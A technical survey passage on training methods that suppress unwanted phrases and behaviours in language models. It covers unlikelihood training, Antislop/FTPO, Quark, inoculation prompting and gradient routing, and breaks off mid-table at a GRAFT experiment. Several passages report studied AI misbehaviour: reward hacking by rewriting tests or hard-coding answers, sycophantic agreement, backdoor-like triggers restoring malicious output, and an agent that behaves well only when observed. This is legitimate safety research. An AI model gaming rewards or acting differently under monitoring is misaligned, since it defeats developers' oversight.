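*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the model with a copy whose prompt introduces a flaw, and pushes the model away from tokens that are sensitive to the flaw. This works less well for a continuation that is already very likely. A copy prompted to use the formula would make "not" much more likely, but it could hardly raise the probability of the second "it's", which is already 0.95. The comparison would therefore single out the entry token and miss the continuation. The method's loss would add to this imbalance because it gives the most weight to tokens of low to middling probability.

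### When the scores do not measure credit

A self-teacher's predictions may also differ from a response for reasons unrelated to the fault. *EOPSA* (2026), which applies self-distillation to safety, gives an example. At one position, the self-teacher gave "handle" a higher probability than "approach", with a KL divergence of 3.94. At another, it gave "But", which began a refusal, a higher probability than "Then", which continued a harmful line of thought, and the divergence was only 1.19. Ranking tokens by divergence would put the change of style above the change from harmful reasoning to refusal. The method instead sorts tokens by category and updates only 8 of the 128 tokens in this example.

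*When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) found a similar problem in reasoning tasks, where disagreement between the model and the teacher only weakly predicted which of the teacher's suggested tokens were worth following.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, worked out when such scores amount to credit. Let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ among responses that will succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability among those that will fail. Bayes' rule gives

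$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}\mid v)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}P$ means $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. This ratio ranks tokens by how much they help. But a model that reads a helpful or misleading hint need not reproduce $q_1$ or $q_0$, because a hint may also change its wording, format or length.

Adding token scores greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it on AIME 2025 competition problems. GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 64.2% accuracy, while five ways of adding token scores gave 24.2% to 33.9%. For each response, a judge wrote a helpful and a misleading explanation, and the researchers computed the token scores by comparing the model's probabilities under the two. Averaged over a response, the scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong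 one only 50.5% of the time. The judge could pick the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so it had information that the model's token probabilities did not capture.

The scores worked in biology, where the feedback was the correct answer. They ranked correct responses above wrong ones in 81% to 92% of comparisons, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 27 to 28 points. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare these results with GRPO. In a separate biology experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, GRPO reached 59.9% after five hours of training, slightly ahead of SDPO's 56.8%.

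A self-teacher should find it easier to recognise "It's not X, it's Y" than to find an error in a proof, so the failure on AIME may not carry over to mannerisms. A developer can check this before training by measuring whether the scores fall on the phrase or on unrelated words. To preserve uses of the phrase that make a useful correction, the judge would have to object only to the needless ones, and the model would be trained on any mistakes the judge made.

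## Training on the token where the sequence begins

A developer who already knows the wording of an undesired sequence can find it by searching the text, without a critic or a self-teacher. Training the model never to write the sequence's first token, the entry token, would prevent the whole sequence, but acceptable text often begins with the same token.

### Banning a token outright

The crudest remedy involves no training. During generation, the software subtracts a large number, such as 100, from a banned token's logit, which reduces its probability to practically zero everywhere. This works if the unwanted word is a single token, but not for a word like "catatonic", because banning its first token, "cat", also blocks other words that start with that token. Banning "not" to prevent "It's not X, it's Y" would likewise remove "not" from everything the model writes.

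Software can instead act only when the last piece of a banned word appears. Jon, Variš and colleagues compared the two approaches for English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023). One version discarded any candidate translation that contained a fragment of a banned word, and the other discarded only those that contained the whole word. In one test, they banned the words in a first translation that did not appear in human reference translations. At the strictest setting, COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, fell from 0.599 to 0.577 with whole-word bans and to 0.476 with fragment bans. At milder settings, the whole-word version was not always better.

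### Unlikelihood training

Training-time penalties on phrases go back to 2019, when Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, tried to stop models from repeating themselves. For each unwanted token $c$, their method adds a term to the training loss:

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

In the version for whole sequences, the model writes a continuation, and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated run of words. Fine-tuning for 1,500 updates reduced the share of repeated four-word runs from 44.2% to 13.7% in text generated by always choosing the most likely next word. The share fell to 5.8% in a model that had also been trained with a token-level penalty throughout its earlier training. In human text, the share was 0.6%.

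Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method to dialogue. They penalised a word only if the model used it more often than people did, and the penalty grew with the excess. This cut the share of very common words by nine percentage points, to the human rate. The human rate is also the sensible target for a mannerism. For contradictions, they penalised every token of the contradictory sentence.

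Unlike a policy gradient, unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most certain of. The derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the token's logit is $p$, so in the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99, one penalised sample pushes the three logits down by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99. A policy gradient with an advantage of −1 pushes them down by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.01. Unlikelihood training therefore acts mainly on the continuation. But it also penalises the harmless words inside the sequence, such as "a" and "course", and because the weights are shared, those penalties can affect other text.

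### The Antislop sampler

The sampler that Paech and colleagues released with *Antislop* in October 2025 waits until the whole pattern has appeared, so it can spare acceptable text with the same opening. It runs while the model generates:

1. The software searches the text for banned patterns as new tokens arrive.
2. When it finds one, it returns to the pattern's first token and discards everything from there on.
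3. It multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a ban strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again from the adjusted probabilities, leaving out tokens that are much less likely than the favourite, and the model continues from there.

If the model picks the same token again, the software allows the pattern. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. A ban of strength 0.2 lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is then about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", which is below this example's cut-off of one tenth, so the model still writes "tapestry". A strength of 1 is effectively a complete ban.

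In the running example, whenever the formula follows "It's", the sampler at full strength would replace it with text that doesn't begin with "not". It would leave harmless sentences such as "It's not raining" unchanged.

The sampler is slow because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. Paech and colleagues measured a 69% drop in speed with 1,000 banned patterns and a 96% drop with 8,000, although they describe these as worst cases. The sampler also leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the sampler gets the formula as often as before.

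### One rejected token and several alternatives

Paech and colleagues turn the sampler's corrections into training data to build the suppression into the model's weights. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text up to that point, the token that began the pattern, and several plausible replacements. In one example, the text begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the rejected token is "Elara", a name that Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, wrote about 85,000 times as often as people do. The chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

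Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) then trains the model on that one position. Like DPO, it uses a fixed set of preference examples and no reinforcement learning. Each comparison ends at that token, so the two sides have no shared ending that could lose probability through likelihood displacement.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}.$$

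The first part raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. If $\Delta_c$ is the logit of chosen token $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\!\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_c w_c},$$

where $m$ is a margin, set to 2 by default. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the chosen token trails the rejected one, shrinks once it leads, and reaches 0 when the lead equals the margin. At that point the chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, and training stops pushing them apart.

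With four chosen tokens at the margin, the rejected token has about 3% of the five tokens' combined probability, compared with 12% when there is only one chosen token. Using several chosen tokens also spreads the removed probability among them, whereas an ordinary policy gradient tends to give it to whichever alternative was already most likely.

The second part, target regularisation, keeps the chosen and rejected logits from moving too far from their values in the original model. The penalty is zero up to a threshold, then grows with the square of the excess. The third part applies the same kind of penalty to the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary, but without a threshold, to keep them at their original values.

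Both of these parts act on logits instead of probabilities. When the rejected token loses probability, other tokens gain it. A KL penalty would count that gain as a departure from the original model and push unrelated logits to compensate. A penalty on the logits themselves avoids this.

Paech and colleagues tested the margin and the target regularisation on Gemma-3-12B, whose original writing score was 67.8 out of 100:

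| Version of FTPO | Suppression | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2% | 19.6 |
| No target regularisation | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Target regularisation eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 |

With the larger margin, training hardly ever switched off, and the model ended up repeating single words. Pressure that removes more of the banned patterns evidently also damages the writing unless something limits it.

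### Results on Gemma-3-12B

The main experiment compared FTPO with DPO on the same single-token examples, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Each model generated 1,000 stories, and GPT-5 scored their quality. Suppression is the reduction in banned patterns relative to the original model.

| Method and measure | 2,000 patterns | 4,000 patterns | 8,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
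| FTPO, suppression | 92.4% | 90.2% | 83.4% |
| FTPO, writing quality | 68.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| DPO, suppression | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| DPO, writing quality | 63.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |

The sampler suppressed 100% of the patterns, and its stories scored higher than the original model's. Token banning reduced the quality score to 28 with 8,000 patterns, and Paech and colleagues consider it unusable even with 2,000.

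FTPO preserved writing quality with all three lists, but its advantage over DPO in suppressing the patterns shrank from about ten points to two as the list grew. DPO also made the vocabulary less varied, and with 8,000 patterns an index of lexical diversity fell to 74% of its original value under DPO, compared with 95% under FTPO. Side effects on knowledge were small and inconsistent. FTPO lowered the MMLU score from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shortest list and left it almost unchanged with the longest.

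The DPO runs in the table used $\beta=0.1$, which allows large departures from the original model. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising $\beta$ to 1 kept DPO's quality loss below 1%, but suppression was only 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO therefore still outperforms DPO at this gentler setting, but its advantage there is stronger suppression rather than less damage to the writing.

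Results on other models were mixed. With 1,000 patterns, FTPO reached 89.5% suppression on Mistral-Small-3.2 without lowering its writing score. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition after training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer and reached 66.4% suppression.

These rates are weaker evidence about long sequences than they seem. The published configuration reserves half of the 2,000-item list for single words and half for phrases of two or three words, not counting common words such as "a" and "the". The reported suppression rate covers the whole list, so it doesn't show how well FTPO removed the phrases. The configuration also leaves out the patterns for "It's not X, it's Y". The experiment on that formula used only the sampler, which reduced the formula's rate to zero in Qwen3-4B.

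### Harmless text with the same first token

The first token of "Elara" is a good target because few other sentences need it, but "not" is a worse one. When the sampler backtracks from "It's not a course. It's a journey", it records the text up to and including "It's", with "not" as the rejected token. If the model had written "It's not raining" instead, the sampler would have had nothing to correct and made no record. The training data therefore contain only the cases where "not" led to the formula, even though harmless uses of "not" may follow identical text.

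In the default-settings test above, the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.9 on average. In the running example, a drop of that size would by itself reduce the probability of "not" after "It's" from 20% to about 0.5%. "It's not raining" would become rarer in the same proportion, and the continuation would survive wherever a text already contained "It's not a course". Context limits the effect on other words more in the case of "catatonic", because FTPO rejects "cat" mainly where the story was heading for "catatonic" and few other words starting with "cat" would fit.

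To test whether banned phrases remain available when needed, Paech and colleagues asked for 500-word stories that used a given banned phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them fully on request. This is a useful check against excessive bans, but it doesn't measure the loss of other sentences that share a first token with the phrase, or of apt uses that nobody requested.

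However, the FTPO loss is not specific to the first token. Its gradient depends on the gap between two logits, so it does not shrink when the model is nearly certain of the rejected token. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the preference loss pushes the rejected logit down with a gradient of about 0.999, compared with 0.01 for the policy gradient above.

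A developer could therefore train at the second "it's" in "It's not a course, it's a journey", with "so" among the alternatives. The model would then complete the pattern less often, without the training targeting "not". Because predictions in different contexts share weights, the training might also make "it's" less likely after other commas. Paech and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Penalising tokens that look too good

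Antislop needs a list of patterns before training starts. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* (GAA), a blog post, describes a variant of PPO that identifies tokens to penalise during reinforcement learning. It targets habits that a flawed reward encourages, such as the creature words in OpenAI's models. The reasoning is that fluent, relevant writing depends on many words together, so if one token raises the reward dramatically, the scoring is probably flawed.

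At every position, the algorithm notes the token with the highest probability, $x^\star$, whether or not the model samples it. The critic then estimates how much $x^\star$ would raise the expected reward. Each update combines two gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+a\,\nabla J_x+b\,\nabla J_{x^\star}.$$

$J_x$ is the ordinary PPO objective for the sampled tokens, and $J_{x^\star}$ is the same objective for the likeliest tokens. The coefficient $b$ is zero or negative, so the second term makes a suspicious token less likely. The two coefficients are

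$$a=(1-\eta)(1+\sigma)+\eta(1-\sigma)^{10},$$

$$b=-(1-\eta)\sigma+\eta\big[(1-\sigma)^{10}-1\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the probability of $x^\star$ and $\sigma$ is how far its advantage exceeds that of the sampled token, in standard deviations. If there is no excess, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which is ordinary PPO. With an excess of 0.2, $b$ is −0.27 when the token has a probability of 0.1, and −0.82 when it has a probability of 0.9. The ordinary update also shrinks, with $a$ falling from 1.09 to 0.22. The penalty is harsher for a likely token because the sampled token is then usually the same one, so a large gap between them is more surprising.

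A test of GAA compared 50 copies of GPT-2 small trained with it to 50 trained with ordinary PPO. Every text began with "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward measured how positive the text was, on a scale from about −0.5 to 0.5, except that any text containing "Nietzsche" received 1. The name appeared in 85% of texts after ordinary training and 26% after GAA. With the Nietzsche bonus excluded, the two groups' texts scored about equally for positive sentiment.

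The test was small, with one prompt and one bonus word. The reward of the GAA models also rose above 0.5 towards the end of training, which is possible only by using the name, so the method may delay the exploit more than prevent it. Training took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as ordinary PPO. The premise also doesn't always hold, because a single correct digit in a mathematical answer can legitimately decide the whole reward.

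One reader of the post objected that the experiment suited GAA unusually well, because only one token triggered the bonus and GAA examines one token at each position. The reader argued that if two tokens triggered the bonus, GAA could not penalise both at once.

An exploit that spans several tokens is even harder to suppress. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point for "It's not X, it's Y". Writing "not" after "It's" raises the expected bonus from 0.1 to 0.5, but if "a" is more likely than "not" at that position, GAA never examines "not". When the model reaches the second "it's", that token is already 95% likely, so writing it raises the expected bonus by only about 0.05. Neither token receives much of a penalty. A token between them, such as the comma after "course", might receive a larger one if it is the most likely token at its position and makes the rest of the formula nearly certain.

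The author suggests computing advantages for groups of tokens instead of single tokens. For a short fixed phrase, this could capture an effect that no single token has. The algorithm would still have to choose which groups to evaluate, and "It's not a course, it's a journey" is about ten tokens long, with almost anything able to replace "a course" and "a journey". The author reports no test of this method.

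Another reader proposed averaging the reward over copies of the response in which a few tokens have changed. This would weaken long exploits more than short ones. If five tokens of a 100-token response change at random, a one-token exploit survives in 95% of copies, while one that needs ten exact tokens survives in 58%. The changes would also damage good passages, so the averaged reward would partly measure that damage.

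### Variants and behaviour with no fixed first token

A method that searches for patterns can find only the patterns someone has specified. For the "not X, but Y" family, Paech and colleagues supply five regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variable words. As printed, they require the word "but", a dash, or a mark such as a full stop or semicolon between the two halves, so they match "It's not a course. It's a journey" but miss the same sentence with a comma. They would also flag "It's not the processor. It's the disk" even if the reader needed that correction, because a regular expression matches only the wording.

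Models also replace a banned pattern with a close variant. Jon and colleagues found that their translation models replaced banned words with other forms of the same word, which is easy in Czech because words take many endings. Training the model with word stems instead of dictionary forms reduced the problem, but many cases remained. Comments in Antislop's configuration file recommend analysing the model's output again after the first round of bans, and note that further rounds catch overused patterns that emerge later. A model trained with FTPO can also develop new overused patterns, which would be missing from training examples collected beforehand.

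Some undesired behaviour has no characteristic wording. A model acting as a counsellor may keep asking several questions at once, and such a question can begin with almost any word. There is no single token to reject, so the developer has to describe the behaviour and have a judge look for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and describes any undesirable habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model then checks every response for the listed habits, and each habit it finds lowers that response's reward by half a point.

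They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model than most in this field, on counselling and creative writing. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew just as fast until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. By the end of training, counselling replies showed fewer than two of the discovered habits on average with Dynalize, compared with more than four under ordinary training. Quality was also higher with the penalties, with final scores of 3.80 versus 3.37 on a counselling benchmark and 60.5 versus 54.8 on a creative writing benchmark.

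The rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common persisted at low rates until the end of training, and the list of penalties tended to grow. This resembles substitution, but the reward model rewarded such habits throughout, so some of the later ones might have appeared anyway. Dynalize also subtracts its penalty from the score of the whole response. It can recognise a habit in any wording, but it is less precise than a method that trains on one token.

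## Separating the behaviour by labels, instructions or dedicated weights

Developers don't need to find the offending tokens if they can make the whole behaviour depend on a label, an instruction or a set of weights that they leave out when people use the model. The model can still write "It's not X, it's Y" during training. Someone still has to recognise or describe the bad responses.

### Sorting responses by reward

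The version with labels is the oldest. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 models in a loop:

1. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. All of them go into a pool, which also keeps the responses from earlier rounds.
2. The software sorts the pool by reward and divides it into equal groups, five of them in the toxicity experiment. Each group has its own control token, an extra token in the model's input that identifies the group.
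3. The model learns to imitate the responses in every group, each time with that group's control token in its input.
4. The model writes new responses with the best group's token in its input, and the loop starts again.

If $c_k$ is the control token of group $k$ and $p_0$ the original model, the imitation step maximises the average of

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)\big).$$

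After training, the best group's token always stays in the input.

Lu and colleagues classify Quark as reinforcement learning because the model learns from rewards for its own samples. But Quark has no negative gradient, because it trains the model to imitate bad responses too, under a different label. It therefore doesn't directly penalise "It's not raining" for sharing the word "not" with the formula.

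In the earlier example with A, B and G, the undesired text "A B" makes up 9% of samples, so all of it falls in the lowest fifth of the pool. A model that imitated the top fifth perfectly would therefore behave like the ideal self-teacher, which never writes "A B" but still writes the acceptable text "A G". The pool also helps with the shortage of bad examples, because a response stays available for training long after the model stops producing similar ones.

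The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 large and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with PPO as the main comparison. Lower is better in every row.

| | Original model | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst of 25 samples | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic sample | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity of the output | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |

Quark's lead was larger on prompts for creative stories, which were not part of training. Quark produced a toxic sample for 1.8% of these prompts, compared with 4.8% for PPO and 61.0% for the original model.

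A separate sentiment experiment comes closer to the second test of success, the chance of completing an undesired sequence once it has begun. Lu and colleagues trained the model to continue text positively. After neutral openings, 95.0% of its continuations were positive, but after negative openings only 46.6% were. PPO had the same weakness (94.1% and 43.1%). Some negative openings call for a negative continuation, so coherence explains part of the gap. Still, the label had less influence once the text had started negatively, because the top group contains few responses that start badly and then recover, which leaves the model few examples of recovery to learn from.

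The bad examples were useful as long as they had labels. Training on the best group alone, without control tokens, gave a worst-sample toxicity of 0.263 on the validation prompts, compared with 0.194 for the full method. Training on that group alone with its control token lowered toxicity to 0.115 but damaged the writing. Perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the variety of two-word combinations fell by nearly half.

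For repetition, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with the unlikelihood training described in the previous section. They used the smaller GPT-2 base model and had it always choose the most likely next token, which makes repetition especially common.

| Training | Repeated two-word runs | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language modelling | 69.2% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 3.00 |
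| Both | 18.8% | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone, probably because it penalises the repeated tokens themselves, while Quark's label only reflects how repetitive the whole text is. Combining the two worked best, so a label on the whole response can still help when repeated tokens are already penalised.

The weakness is that the model is also trained to write the worst responses, so anyone who can insert the lowest group's control token can ask for them. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the stored parameters for the low-reward control tokens before release. The model would still keep the rest of what it learned from those responses, and a user with access to the weights could probably train a new control token to bring them back.

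### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

An ordinary instruction can replace the control token. Two groups published this idea, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. It applies when training data demonstrate a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour together. The developer leaves the responses unchanged but edits the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. When later prompts omit that request, the model shows the behaviour less often than it would after ordinary training on the same responses.

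In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, all written in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but without the capitals. In another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the Spanish instruction was added only to the prompts for the Spanish half, the model answered in French.

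Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the logit of a demonstrated token is $1-p$, the factor from earlier sections. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The remaining push acts in a context that contains the instruction, and it affects other contexts only to the extent that the network represents them similarly.

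The meaning of the instruction matters, as this account predicts. Training on code with hidden security flaws is known to make models express malicious views on unrelated subjects. An instruction describing the flaws prevented most of this spread, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention them had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a Qwen model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The same test with a persona called Alice, who writes in capitals, gave a weaker result, so the explanation is incomplete.

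*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on four other kinds of data. It also checked whether an instruction that strongly elicits the behaviour before training also prevents it well. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicits the behaviour and how well it prevents it.

| Model | Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
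|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Programming solutions | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews | Rating a review higher if it mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Common-divisor problems | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | 0.69 |

With a suitable instruction, the unwanted behaviour became rarer in all four settings, and the model largely kept the useful skill. In another programming experiment, Qwen-2-7B trained entirely on solutions that hard-coded the expected answer. With two of the four instructions, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because the bad solutions also taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

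Small changes in wording could have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise less, but most left its agreement with wrong answers as high as before or higher. A developer who wants to prevent "It's not X, it's Y" would therefore have to ask for that construction rather than for dramatic writing in general.

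### How an instruction can bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when the context prompts it, which resembles a backdoor with the training instruction as the trigger. Tan and colleagues found that different instructions at test time could bring malicious answers back fairly easily, including an instruction about code security that they had never used in training. Even without such instructions, inoculated models gave malicious answers in rare cases.

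Wichers and colleagues found a more limited problem. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B base, also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A model that still writes "It's not X, it's Y" when a user asks for it does little harm, and the construction is sometimes useful. For dangerous text, a behaviour that an instruction can restore fails the second test. An opening such as "It's not a course," could act like the instruction, because it also makes the rest of the formula likely.

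The instructions had modest side effects on good output. When Wichers and colleagues used them on data without the unwanted behaviour, performance on the main tasks did not fall significantly, though training on the Reddit data with the instruction made one model worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' GPT-4.1 experiment, the Spanish instruction also weakened the model's tendency to write in capitals, which it was not meant to affect.

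Inoculation also fails if the model ignores the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit it, possibly because the original model refused. Rewording helped, and the best of ten versions asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection also weakens with longer training, perhaps because training gradually changes what the instruction means to the model.

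The technique can help with behaviour set off by unknown triggers, which an ordinary policy gradient cannot suppress. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token largely disabled the trigger, although it didn't name the trigger or identify the affected examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect that one existed.

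Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says that concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues used inoculation during reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. This could work with GRPO because, if the instruction makes every response in a group use the formula, differences in their scores cannot come from whether they use it, and the updates to the formula's tokens should largely cancel.

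That argument is about habits that training would otherwise strengthen. Inoculation during reinforcement learning might stop a biased reward model from making the formula more common, but it has no mechanism for removing a formula the model already overuses.

### Training dedicated weights

In *Gradient Routing* (October 2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed confining an unwanted capability to one part of the network during training and then deleting that part. Deleted weights are harder to restore than a control token or an instruction, which can appear again in a later prompt.

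The developer divides the weights into a main part, $\theta_R$, and a dedicated part, $\theta_F$. Both usually help to produce the output. When an example carries the unwanted label, the software sets some or all of the gradient outside $\theta_F$ to zero. In the strictest version, the update changes from $(g_R,g_F)$ to $(0,g_F)$. Other examples train the network normally. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

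In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" as well as "California". They call this effect absorption. Once the dedicated weights have learned features from labelled examples, those features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, so the prediction errors shrink and the rest of the network has less to learn. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation may be related to absorption, but they did not test the connection.

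Absorption could help against a mannerism with many variants. If the developer labels only the most common wording of "It's not X, it's Y", the dedicated weights might absorb paraphrases too. But they might also absorb useful corrections such as "It's not the processor, it's the disk", which resemble the labelled examples at least as closely as the paraphrases do.

### When some bad examples have no label

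Cloud and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete labels by trying to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering (training without the labelled stories). With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

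A comparison method gave forest stories and other stories separate components. It failed unless every label was present, because the forest component wasn't active on unlabelled forest stories and so couldn't learn from them. The dedicated weights evidently have to stay active on all text during training.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. At first, deleting the dedicated part damaged predictions on general text as much as on text about dangerous biology. The researchers then trained the model briefly to repair it, and retrained it on two biology examples to try to restore the knowledge. Its loss was still 0.182 above the original on the dangerous text, but only 0.032 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation barely changed the 0.182 figure, so the deletion had removed more than the ability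 to predict those words.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that blocks updates to the main weights more strictly. It also switches off the dedicated weights on some known good examples, so that the model learns to work without them. To measure what leaked into the rest of the network, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and then deleted its Spanish weights. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

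The model was also slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on biology again. It took 350 steps to recover, as many as a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after training, by a method called RMU, recovered in 50 steps. Shilov and colleagues' method needed roughly 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. They expect that the model could still use the missing information if the prompt supplied it. For an undesired sequence of ordinary words, an example of the sentence form could be enough.

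These language-model experiments concerned pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Cloud and colleagues also ran one small reinforcement learning test, using REINFORCE to train an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the developer could check the outcome of only some episodes, and the agent could see which ones. With an ordinary penalty, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when under observation and to approach a nearby ghost otherwise. Routing the checked episodes into separate diamond and ghost modules prevented this. With 5% of squares under observation, the diamond module did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

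### Gradient routing in GRPO

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought the technique to GRPO training of language models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of weights to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. A monitor reads each finished response and flags it if it recognises unwanted behaviour. If $\ell$ is the GRPO loss of a response, the gradients for the two adapters are proportional to

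$$g_R:\quad\sum_{\text{unflagged}}\nabla_{\theta_R}\ell+\sum_{\text{anchor}}\nabla_{\theta_R}\ell,$$

$$g_F:\quad\sum_{\text{unflagged}}\nabla_{\theta_F}\ell+2\sum_{\text{flagged}}\nabla_{\theta_F}\ell.$$

The anchor responses come from a separate set of tasks that offer no opportunity for the unwanted behaviour. The model performs these tasks with the forget adapter switched off, which is how it will run after training, once the developer deletes the adapter.

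A flagged response keeps its full reward. If the reward favours a bad habit, the model learns the habit, but the flagged responses train it only into the forget adapter. The retain adapter gets no penalty for tokens that good and bad responses share, so flagging does not make a sentence like "It's not raining" rarer.

Ward and colleagues also leave flagged responses out of the average used to calculate advantages. Suppose a flagged response gets a reward of 1 and three unflagged ones get 1, 0 and 0. The average of all four is 0.5, and using it would give the unflagged responses advantages that add up to −0.5, which would make the ordinary words they share less likely. The average of the unflagged rewards alone is one third, so using it makes their advantages add up to zero and preserves the cancellation described earlier.

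The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the program that tests it, so it could cheat by replacing the test, removing a rule from it or changing the puzzle. The monitor recognised only replaced tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts.

| Training method | Outcome after training |
|---|---|
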